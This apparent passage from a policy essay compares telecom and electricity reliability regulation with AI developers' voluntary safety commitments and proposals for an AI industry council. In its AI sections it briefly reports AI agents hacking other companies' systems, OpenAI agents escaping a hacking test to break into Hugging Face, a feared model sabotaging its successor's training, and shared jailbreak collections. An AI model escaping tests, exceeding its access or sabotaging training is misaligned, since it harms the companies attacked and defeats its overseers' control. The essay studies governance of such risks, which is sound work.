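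But a company that is better able to inspect itself may not want to. Braithwaite thought voluntary programmes would stop violations that cost a company money, and some that cost it nothing, but that managers would commonly ignore more expensive advice. The invented carrier that lost $600,000 a year by adopting a useful practice was in that position. His remedy has five steps:

1. The law sets minimum standards and makes each large company write detailed rules to suit its own business.
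2. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after outsiders have had a chance to comment.
3. An independent compliance group inside the company checks that staff follow the rules.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. Failing to do so is a crime.
5. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, make some spot checks of their own, and prosecute companies that break the approved rules.

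Under this system, a carrier might plan to audit its 911 circuits every three months and its other backup circuits every year. The FCC could reject that timetable as too slow. If the auditors then found two 911 circuits on one cable and managers refused to pay for a second route, the compliance director would have to report it. The FCC's current 911 certification rule makes a company officer answerable for audits, but the FCC doesn't approve a plan in advance under that rule.

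Approving thousands of plans may be less expensive than it sounds. Officials who approved coal companies' plans for mine roofs, dust and ventilation told Braithwaite that most took only a couple of working days each, while an unusual plan could take up to thirty. At that rate, if 1,000 carriers submitted plans and 50 were unusual, the FCC would need about 3,400 working days, or roughly 15 people for a year. Small carriers could copy a model plan from ATIS, just as mining companies filled in standard questionnaires.

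Separate plans also allow different standards for different companies. Braithwaite cites research by Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that a stricter uniform standard can make overall performance worse, because some companies decide that breaking it is cheaper than complying. A regulator could ask more of a large carrier that is building a new network than of a rural one with old equipment. Some limits should still apply to everyone. Braithwaite thought, for example, that no company should be able to negotiate the maximum amount of dust in a coal mine. In telecom, a good candidate for a universal rule would be requiring a second proof of identity from anyone who manages core routers.

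He admits he has no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies will write loopholes into their rules. In partial defence, he argues that companies already exploit loopholes in government rules, and that courts find it easier to convict under a simple rule written for one company than under a complicated one written for all.

No one can guarantee the compliance group's independence, because managers can cut its budget, refuse its travel requests or give it bad offices. Braithwaite's best evidence that such groups can still work comes from American coal mines, where company examiners regularly recorded serious violations in books that government inspectors could read. He also saw tough compliance groups win arguments in drug companies, but he relied heavily there on interviews with executives, who had reasons to praise their own systems.

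One of his early examples came from the FCC. It required radio stations to have a responsible employee review doubtful records before playing them, rather than defining which song lyrics promoted illegal drugs. The agency tried a simple form of this approach long before it had a reliability council.

### Making companies plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies a broader family of rules that make companies plan for a public goal. Some of these rules require the regulator to approve the plan. The paper compares this family with rules that specify equipment or actions and rules that specify results.

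| What the rule covers | Telecom example | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or actions | Keep 24 hours of backup power in every central office | Companies are alike, and one solution suits them all |
| Results | Keep 911 outages below a set number of hours a year | The regulator can measure the result cheaply |
| Planning | Find the weak points in the network and write a plan to fix them | Companies differ, and results are hard to measure |

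By this test, compulsory planning suits telecom security better than ordinary reliability. The FCC already receives reports of large outages, so it could set targets for at least some of them. It can't set a useful target for undetected spying, because a carrier with poor monitoring would appear to meet it.

Requiring companies only to plan may be enough if they will gain from adopting the measures they find. A carrier that finds a cheap way to prevent costly outages will probably use it. But a carrier gains little from blocking the secret tracking of its customers, so a regulator would have to check that its plan was honest and that it carried the plan out.

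Food safety shows how hard this can be. In the late 1990s, American regulators began requiring meat and fish processors to identify where contamination could occur, set a safe limit at each point, monitor it and keep records. The companies chose most of the methods. Three years into the fish programme, most processors' plans still broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, usually because the company hadn't fully analysed its hazards.

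The department had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a company was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running.

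Even so, salmonella in the meat and poultry that the department tested fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illness from seven major food bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes. Still, the declines make it hard to dismiss planning rules just because compliance is poor. A company that analyses most of its hazards may prevent some illness even if an inspector marks its plan as incomplete.

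If the FCC required security plans, it would need staff who could tell a good plan from a bad one. It could let outside auditors do some of the work, but it would have to guard against lax ones, as with the assessors in the Warner-Cruz bill. Carriers also have a reason to leave a weakness out of their plans if it is expensive to fix and an inspector is unlikely to find it. The FCC's proposed plans for routing security and for carriers' networks would have raised the same problems.

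### Why persuasion needs penalties behind it

A regulator also has to decide what to do when a company doesn't cooperate. In *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend starting with persuasion, getting tougher if the company cheats, and easing off once it complies. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat.

This arrangement suits companies with mixed motives. Managers who want to do the right thing may resent being treated as cheats and stop cooperating, while those who care only about profit will take advantage of a regulator that never punishes anyone. The regulator often can't tell which kind of manager it is dealing with, and the same manager may behave differently from one month to the next.

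Ayres and Braithwaite drew a regulator's possible responses as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because most cases should end there. The steps above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up one step at a time if the company keeps refusing to comply.

The severe penalties at the top give companies a reason to settle early, but the milder ones in the middle matter just as much. A regulator that can only punish a television station by closing it will hardly ever do so, and the station knows this. The invented carrier saves $600,000 a year by refusing to adopt a practice. If losing its licence would cost it $500 million, but the chance of the regulator revoking it were only one in 1,000 each year, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year and the carrier would still refuse.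 A $2 million fine with a 50 percent chance of being imposed each year would have an expected cost of $1 million a year, so the carrier would adopt the practice.

That assumes the regulator knows about the refusal. If it discovers only one refusal in five, the expected fine falls to $200,000 and the carrier goes back to refusing. With the same fine, the regulator would have to discover more than 60 percent of refusals to deter the carrier. A pyramid without inspections therefore won't deter many refusals, however severe the penalties at the top.

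Escalation also has to be quick enough to deter stalling. If a company can save money by negotiating for three years and then complying without a penalty, it will. Ayres and Braithwaite propose increasing penalties and inspections during the delay. Even then, starting with persuasion can fail with a company that the regulator will never deal with again, or with one so hostile that it would rather close than obey.

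The approach can be gentler than it sounds. Braithwaite's nursing home research found that inspectors who arrived in a friendly mood learned more, because staff took them aside to describe problems that head office wouldn't pay to fix. He also found managers doing expensive things in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, and some said they did them "because it is the law". A mandate may therefore change some companies' behaviour even when the government barely enforces it, whereas a best practice lacks the force of law.

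The evidence that the full pyramid works is weaker than the argument for it. Braithwaite and a colleague studied 96 Australian regulators and found that some, such as the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, had enormous powers but rarely or never used them. This is consistent with the theory that regulators with the strongest powers can rely most on persuasion, but it is equally consistent with the regulated companies having captured these agencies. The study couldn't measure which regulators achieved their goals. On his website, Braithwaite lists later research as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 review of what deters corporate crime, but he is judging his own theory.

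### The missing steps in US telecom

The FCC has something at most levels of the pyramid.

| Level | US telecom example | How the FCC has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Best practices, and notices urging carriers to follow them | Constantly |
| Confidential assurance | The cybersecurity meetings that carriers promised in 2015 | It published no results, and its interest faded in 2017 |
| Company plan | Cybersecurity plans for submarine cables | It withdrew a similar proposal for carriers in 2025 |
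| Certification with alternatives | Yearly 911 certification | Mainly for companies that serve 911 centres |
| Detailed rule | Roaming in disasters; security of alert equipment | Usually after a public failure |
| Fine | Penalties for breaking a law or rule | A carrier can refuse to pay until the government wins in court |
| Loss of licence | Mobile carriers' radio licences | Hard to imagine for a carrier with millions of customers |

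The largest gap is between the first level and the rest. The FCC rarely knows which carriers ignore a best practice, so it can't send them a warning or ask for a plan. Wheeler's 2014 offer of flexibility in return for measurable results could have filled this gap.

When the FCC escalates, it usually does so against a whole industry. Ayres and Braithwaite describe this kind of escalation with a second pyramid, which runs from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to detailed government rules. The mobile carriers' disaster framework moved up that pyramid in 2022. The threat of such a move gives trade associations a reason to discipline their members, since one careless company can lead to a rule for all of them. But industry-wide escalation also subjects careful carriers to the same new rule as careless ones, often years after the careless ones' failures. If the FCC had responded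 to each company separately after Hurricane Michael, it could have asked only the carriers with poor roaming arrangements for a plan.

Carriers also have reason to doubt that the FCC will keep escalating. Its policy on network security changed direction in 2017 and again in 2025, each time after a new chairman took over. A carrier that expects a friendlier commission in two years can wait. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory only works if the regulator has enough staff to notice cheating and its threats remain credible after an election.

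### How electricity standards became compulsory

In November 1965, a power failure that began in Ontario left over 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. Congress considered a law to give federal regulators more power over reliability. Utilities opposed it, arguing that a diverse industry would have more expertise and could be its own critic. In June 1968 they set up a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary standards. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) say in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that the utilities did this partly to forestall federal regulation, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory would predict.

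The voluntary system in electricity worked fairly well for decades because most utilities were monopolies whose regulators let them recover the cost of reliability from customers, plus a profit. Utilities also had reason to watch their neighbours, because one utility's failure could spread to the next. In the 1990s Congress and federal regulators opened the industry to competition. A federal task force set up in 1997 concluded that voluntary cooperation was "clearly unsustainable" now that some companies could no longer count on recovering their costs. American long-distance carriers were already competing when the FCC set up its first reliability council, so the conditions that had helped the voluntary system in electricity were weaker in telecom.

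By 1999 NERC wanted compulsory standards, as long as an industry body kept writing them. Congress didn't act until after the blackout of 14 August 2003. A power line in Ohio shut down after touching a tree that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. An alarm didn't sound, poorly trained staff didn't respond properly, and the failure spread until 52 million people had lost power. Investigators found that NERC couldn't enforce its standards and wasn't structurally independent of the industry.

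The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the standards enforceable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, chose NERC in 2006 to write and enforce them. As FERC describes it, the system now works very differently from the FCC's councils.

| Step | Electricity standards | Telecom best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a standard | FERC can order one, and anyone can request one | The FCC chairman chooses the council's subjects |
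| Drafting | Experts write it in meetings that the public can watch | Working groups can meet in private |
| Voting | Ten groups, mostly from industry, must approve it by a large majority | Members appointed by the FCC chairman vote |
| Final decision | FERC approves or rejects it after public comment | Each carrier decides whether to follow it |
| Checking | Audits, spot checks, investigations and companies' own reports | No regular check of each carrier |
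| Penalty | Can exceed $1 million a day for each violation | None |

NERC delegates most compliance checks to six regional bodies, and companies can ask FERC to review a penalty. More than 80 standards are in force, including 13 on cybersecurity. Another standard requires companies to keep trees away from transmission lines, which addresses how the 2003 blackout started.

The electricity system weakens ATIS's argument that mandates discourage voluntary work. Electricity companies have kept drafting standards that they know FERC can enforce. FERC also runs a voluntary programme that encourages companies to do more than the cybersecurity standards require. Compulsory minimums and voluntary best practices can evidently coexist.

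### Did the electricity standards work?

Macey and colleagues judge that NERC has been reasonably successful in many respects. According to FERC, the 2003 blackout is still the largest in the history of the North American grid. That is encouraging, but blackouts on that scale were also very rare before 2005, so the lack of a larger one since then doesn't show how much the penalties helped.

Figures for all power cuts are even less useful, because most cuts happen on local lines, which the standards don't cover. Major outages in the United States also rose tenfold between the mid-1980s and 2012, but the standards weren't compulsory for most of that period.

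The February 2021 blackout in Texas and neighbouring regions is the most serious evidence against the system. Texas's comptroller estimated that the winter storm killed at least 210 people and cost between $80 billion and $130 billion. NERC had explained how generating equipment failed in a cold spell in 2014, but Texas grid operators ignored its recommendations, according to a news report that Macey and colleagues cite. NERC introduced tougher winter standards after the disaster, repeating the FCC's pattern of giving advice first and making rules after a failure, even though it already had the legal power to propose a binding standard. Natural gas supplies also failed, and NERC has no authority over gas wells.

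Macey and colleagues blame part of NERC's slowness on who controls it. Large utilities that own power stations, transmission lines and local networks can vote in several of the ten voting groups and have influence in as many as five, which effectively lets them block standards they dislike. When Macey and colleagues counted, the group for small electricity users had three registered voters, while the group for owners of transmission lines had 125. They argue that NERC therefore favours the coal, gas and nuclear plants that its established members know best, and has been slow to adapt to wind, solar power and batteries.

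Macey and colleagues want more direct government control, and some of NERC's caution about renewable energy may be sound engineering, but their point about voting is still strong because it depends on published rules and numbers of voters. The 2005 Act gave FERC the final say on each standard, which limits industry control but doesn't end it, because FERC has to work mainly with what the industry sends it. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a subject and can reject a weak one, but the drafting and voting then start again.

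### Britain's code of practice

Britain chose a different arrangement for telecom security. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gives companies that run public networks a legal duty to identify and reduce the risk of security failures and prepare for them. Government regulations add more specific duties, and a code of practice gives detailed guidance on how to meet them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises the companies and can fine them.

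A company doesn't automatically break the law by departing from the code. But if Ofcom suspects a departure, it can require the company to explain, and both Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. A carrier with unusual equipment can therefore use another method, as long as it can justify the choice.

The British arrangement resembles the alternatives in the FCC's 911 certification, but it applies to the security of whole networks. It also has a firmer legal basis than the FCC's 2025 ruling, because Parliament directly created the duty to secure networks. The government writes the code, so British carriers have less control over the text than American utilities have over theirs. There is also no industry vote to show that companies accept the code as practical.

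### What the FCC could copy without a new law

The FCC could adopt several of these features for ordinary telephone service, where its powers are strongest, though each new duty would need a rulemaking.

| Feature | Could the FCC do it now? |
|---|---|
| Ask ATIS or CSRIC to draft a short standard by a deadline, then propose it as a rule | Yes, for services that the FCC can regulate |
| Require voice carriers to follow a practice or explain their alternative | Probably, as it already does for 911 |
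| Approve each voice carrier's own reliability plan | Probably, if it ties the plan to a specific legal power |
| Collect carriers' existing security audits and publish totals | Probably for voice networks; less clearly for broadband |
| Give an industry body power to audit carriers and fine them | No, this would need a law like the 2005 Act |
| Impose a general security duty on broadband and cloud companies | No, this would need a law closer to Britain's |
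| Make it a crime for a compliance director to hide a violation | No, Congress would have to create the offence |

The first measure would change the council's work the most, with the least legal risk. A CSRIC group can now finish its task by recommending that carriers "continue" what they already do. If the FCC asked for a draft rule it could put out for public comment, the group would have to specify which carriers must act, how often and by when. Members might write the weakest standard they thought the FCC would accept. The agency would need its own engineers to recognise this, and would have to be willing to write a stronger version itself.

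A follow-or-explain rule would also give the FCC the adoption data it has lacked since the 1990s. The rule could start with a few practices that an inspector can check, such as separate routes for 911 circuits and a second proof of identity for network administrators. The FCC could then ask for a detailed plan only from carriers with poor explanations, and fine only those that broke their plans.

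Carriers' honesty would depend partly on how the FCC treated those that reported their own problems. Braithwaite describes how the drug company SmithKline found contamination in its nasal sprays in 1979, told the government and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives were discouraged when a government press release gave the impression that regulators had discovered the problem and forced the recall. A carrier that reports a weak point and fixes it should face less scrutiny than one whose weak point the FCC finds after an outage.

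Congress could also strengthen the optional certification in the Warner-Cruz bill by requiring every large carrier either to get certified or to explain to the FCC how it achieves similar protection. Carriers could still choose their methods, and the FCC would know which carriers to inspect first.

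## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI developers have kept some of their voluntary safety commitments and missed others, and outsiders often can't tell which. In the most detailed study, the average company had published evidence for about half of what it promised the White House in 2023. Of 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, eight hadn't done so by November 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

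### What the companies promised

| Promise | Who made it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Whatever each company publishes |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Whether a company has published a framework |
| Companies' own safety frameworks, from September 2023 | 12 companies by late 2025 | Only the promises that are specific enough to test |
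| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a board committee |

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and eight more that September. Apple joined the following year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to report what the models can and can't do, and to protect model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

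The Seoul commitments are stricter on paper. As quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they require each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can make the promise easier to keep by setting them high.

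### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator the company had publicly shown it met. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

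The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. The September group still had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the July group's existing practices were closer to the commitments.

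| Promise | Average score | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% | Companies have commercial reasons to advertise this |
| Help people identify AI-made images and sound | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
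| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point |

The study's results section gives an average score of 22.9 percent for protecting model weights, which is inconsistent with its other figures. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the average could be at most 20.8 percent. The 17 percent given in the study's summary is consistent with those figures.

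A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything, and a company might protect its weights very well without saying how. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

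Some scores are also too generous. A company whose AI doesn't generate images or audio gets four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points, without doing anything. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

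The scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in 2022 could commit, carry on as before and score well, much as networks that already signed their routes could join MANRS with little extra work. Measuring the effect would require scoring the same companies before and after they committed.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

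By November 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, which was one part of what they had promised, though some of the frameworks commit them to very little. Three of the eight companies that hadn't published one were Chinese.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in a young industry, but they also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. They graded what the companies wrote, so a company could behave better than its score suggests.

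It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that this often remains unclear. It also notes that Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had promised to pay for outside reviews. Anthropic's current policy calls for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

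Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it could do without asking anyone outside the company. The missed deadline was a small failure, and Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting it. It could identify the delay exactly because the policy had set a number, which most voluntary commitments don't.

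### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy made if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

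Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stronger future ones to its recommendations for the industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign state's hackers. It now promises to delay a model only in certain situations.

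| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| All its close competitors can make such a case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has one better safeguard at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
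| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The first two promises apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The last situation matters most, because that is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it stated that it would "strongly consider pausing" in them. The public can learn something about Anthropic's intentions from this statement, but nobody could show that the company had broken such a promise.

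### The reasons for the change and the criticism

Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the earlier example of neighbouring carriers, but it is a stronger claim. A carrier that took precautions alone still made its own network safer, whereas Anthropic thinks that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, which may be true, but any developer could say the same about itself.

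In the announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons:

- It was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
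- The company might not be able to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues that the old policy partly worked. To comply with it, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it began using the full set of stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic is describing its own success, but it links a specific change, the filters, to a specific promise, which is better evidence than a compliance score.

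Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10 of that year, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make a formal case, once a model crossed the old threshold, that it had dealt with the risks. It may have had good technical reasons for these changes, but it raised the threshold just as its models were getting close to the old one.

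Williams and Freund were at first somewhat negative about the new policy, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report of high risk will get much less attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and use Anthropic as an excuse. They later viewed the policy more positively, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought it better for the company to be honest about that. They also value the policy's public safety goals and its risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

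The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about the substance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it break them openly rather than silently later.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Under those commitments, a company that can't bring a model's risk below the threshold must not develop or deploy the model, whatever its competitors do. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publicly report that the risk was too high and release the model anyway.

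### A pause without a pledge

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic did slow down, at least partly, on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

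Anthropic's pause on the general release of a model is the best evidence against the view that a company will never hold back once it has dropped a promise to do so. The decision is more than a gesture, because a developer can lose sales and customers by withholding a model. But pausing general release doesn't in itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, and some of the dangers Anthropic worries about, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, arise before release. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it thinks its safeguards are good enough. A firm pledge would at least have given outsiders a published standard to hold it to.

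### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September, two months before Anthropic's pause. The heads of some other large companies, including Microsoft, attended but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments.

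The accord followed reports that AI agents, which are models that can act on computer systems by themselves, had hacked into other companies' systems. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
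4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also leaves open the choice of auditor and testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor, like the carrier in the earlier example that bought its certificate from a lax assessor.

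The companies have since agreed to some dates, which makes the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by the end of 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to learn whether the auditor found anything serious unless the companies publish the results. The carriers' confidential assurances of 2015 had the same weakness.

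The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this could cause antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the signatories don't support making the accord law immediately, and say only that doing so may make sense "over time".

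### Where promises became law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act draw on the companies' frameworks and call for developers of the most advanced models to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that did not sign the Seoul commitments can therefore still have a legal duty to publish one. California also requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund compare to Anthropic's voluntary risk reports.

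Illinois requires safety audits, and California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. California's process could reduce the problem of lax auditors, which the White House accord does not resolve. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, company governance and independent evaluation.

These laws don't solve the problem of vague promises. If a company promises only to take appropriate measures, requiring it to publish its framework gives a regulator little to enforce. A company may also word its framework more cautiously once the law applies to it. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, which may let it set more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without making each one a legal risk.

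If competition keeps companies from being careful alone, as Anthropic argues, they should want laws that bind their competitors too. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to promote such laws than its own reasoning required. The company later drafted a federal bill, which leaked. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and in October Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

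## Would a telecom-style reliability council work for frontier AI?

A council like the FCC's could probably help AI developers keep models under control during training and testing, because developers already have incidents to study and precautions to compare. It would do much less to prevent a disaster such as an AI-assisted biological attack, since the telecom councils learned mainly from failures that had already happened. Telecom also had compulsory outage reports and a regulator that could turn some advice into rules, whereas American AI policy has only fragments of either.

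### Proposals borrowed from other industries

Writers who want a reliability body for AI have mostly looked to electricity, nuclear power and aviation. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) deals with telecom, but it proposes that Indian regulators collect reports of AI failures inside telephone networks.

In CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, Christopher Covino proposes the electricity model, in which an industry body would write and enforce standards for AI developers and a government agency would approve the standards. He objects to rules that bind only the businesses that use AI. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Delta's flights, Delta faced lawsuits and investigations, but Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape them. DSC was in a position similar to CrowdStrike's in 1991, when it supplied the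 faulty software but the FCC regulated its customers.

Covino's other argument is that Republicans and industry would block direct federal regulation, but developers might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. He concedes that the companies could capture a self-regulatory body, so he wants a technically competent agency to oversee it and civil society to have a say. He also admits that the electricity system took decades to develop.

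The nuclear industry has a well-staffed voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to police safety at their plants. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*) use the example of nuclear and aviation bodies to argue that a consortium can use AI companies' expertise without burdening them too much. But several nuclear startups are now reluctant to join INPO (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). A voluntary body may have the least influence over newcomers, who have no shared history of accidents.

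*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how other researchers look to nuclear liability law, which holds a plant's operator liable for accidents and often requires insurance. Similar rules for AI could bring a developer's own loss from a failure closer to the loss society suffers.

The main lesson from aviation is how to encourage candour. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, so pilots can describe their mistakes to an agency that doesn't regulate them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this precedent. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal to separate AI incident reports from liability and have independent authorities investigate, but cautions that no other industry provides a complete template.

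Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

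These proposals involve different jobs, and one body doesn't have to do them all. RAND outlines four arrangements for AI security, ranging from government-enforced standards to self-regulation with government help. One is an industry consortium that certifies companies.

### What already exists

The closest thing to an industry council is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security.

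The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It gives no counts and doesn't identify which company fixed what. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord, aren't among the forum's six members, although the forum plans to try sharing with other developers.

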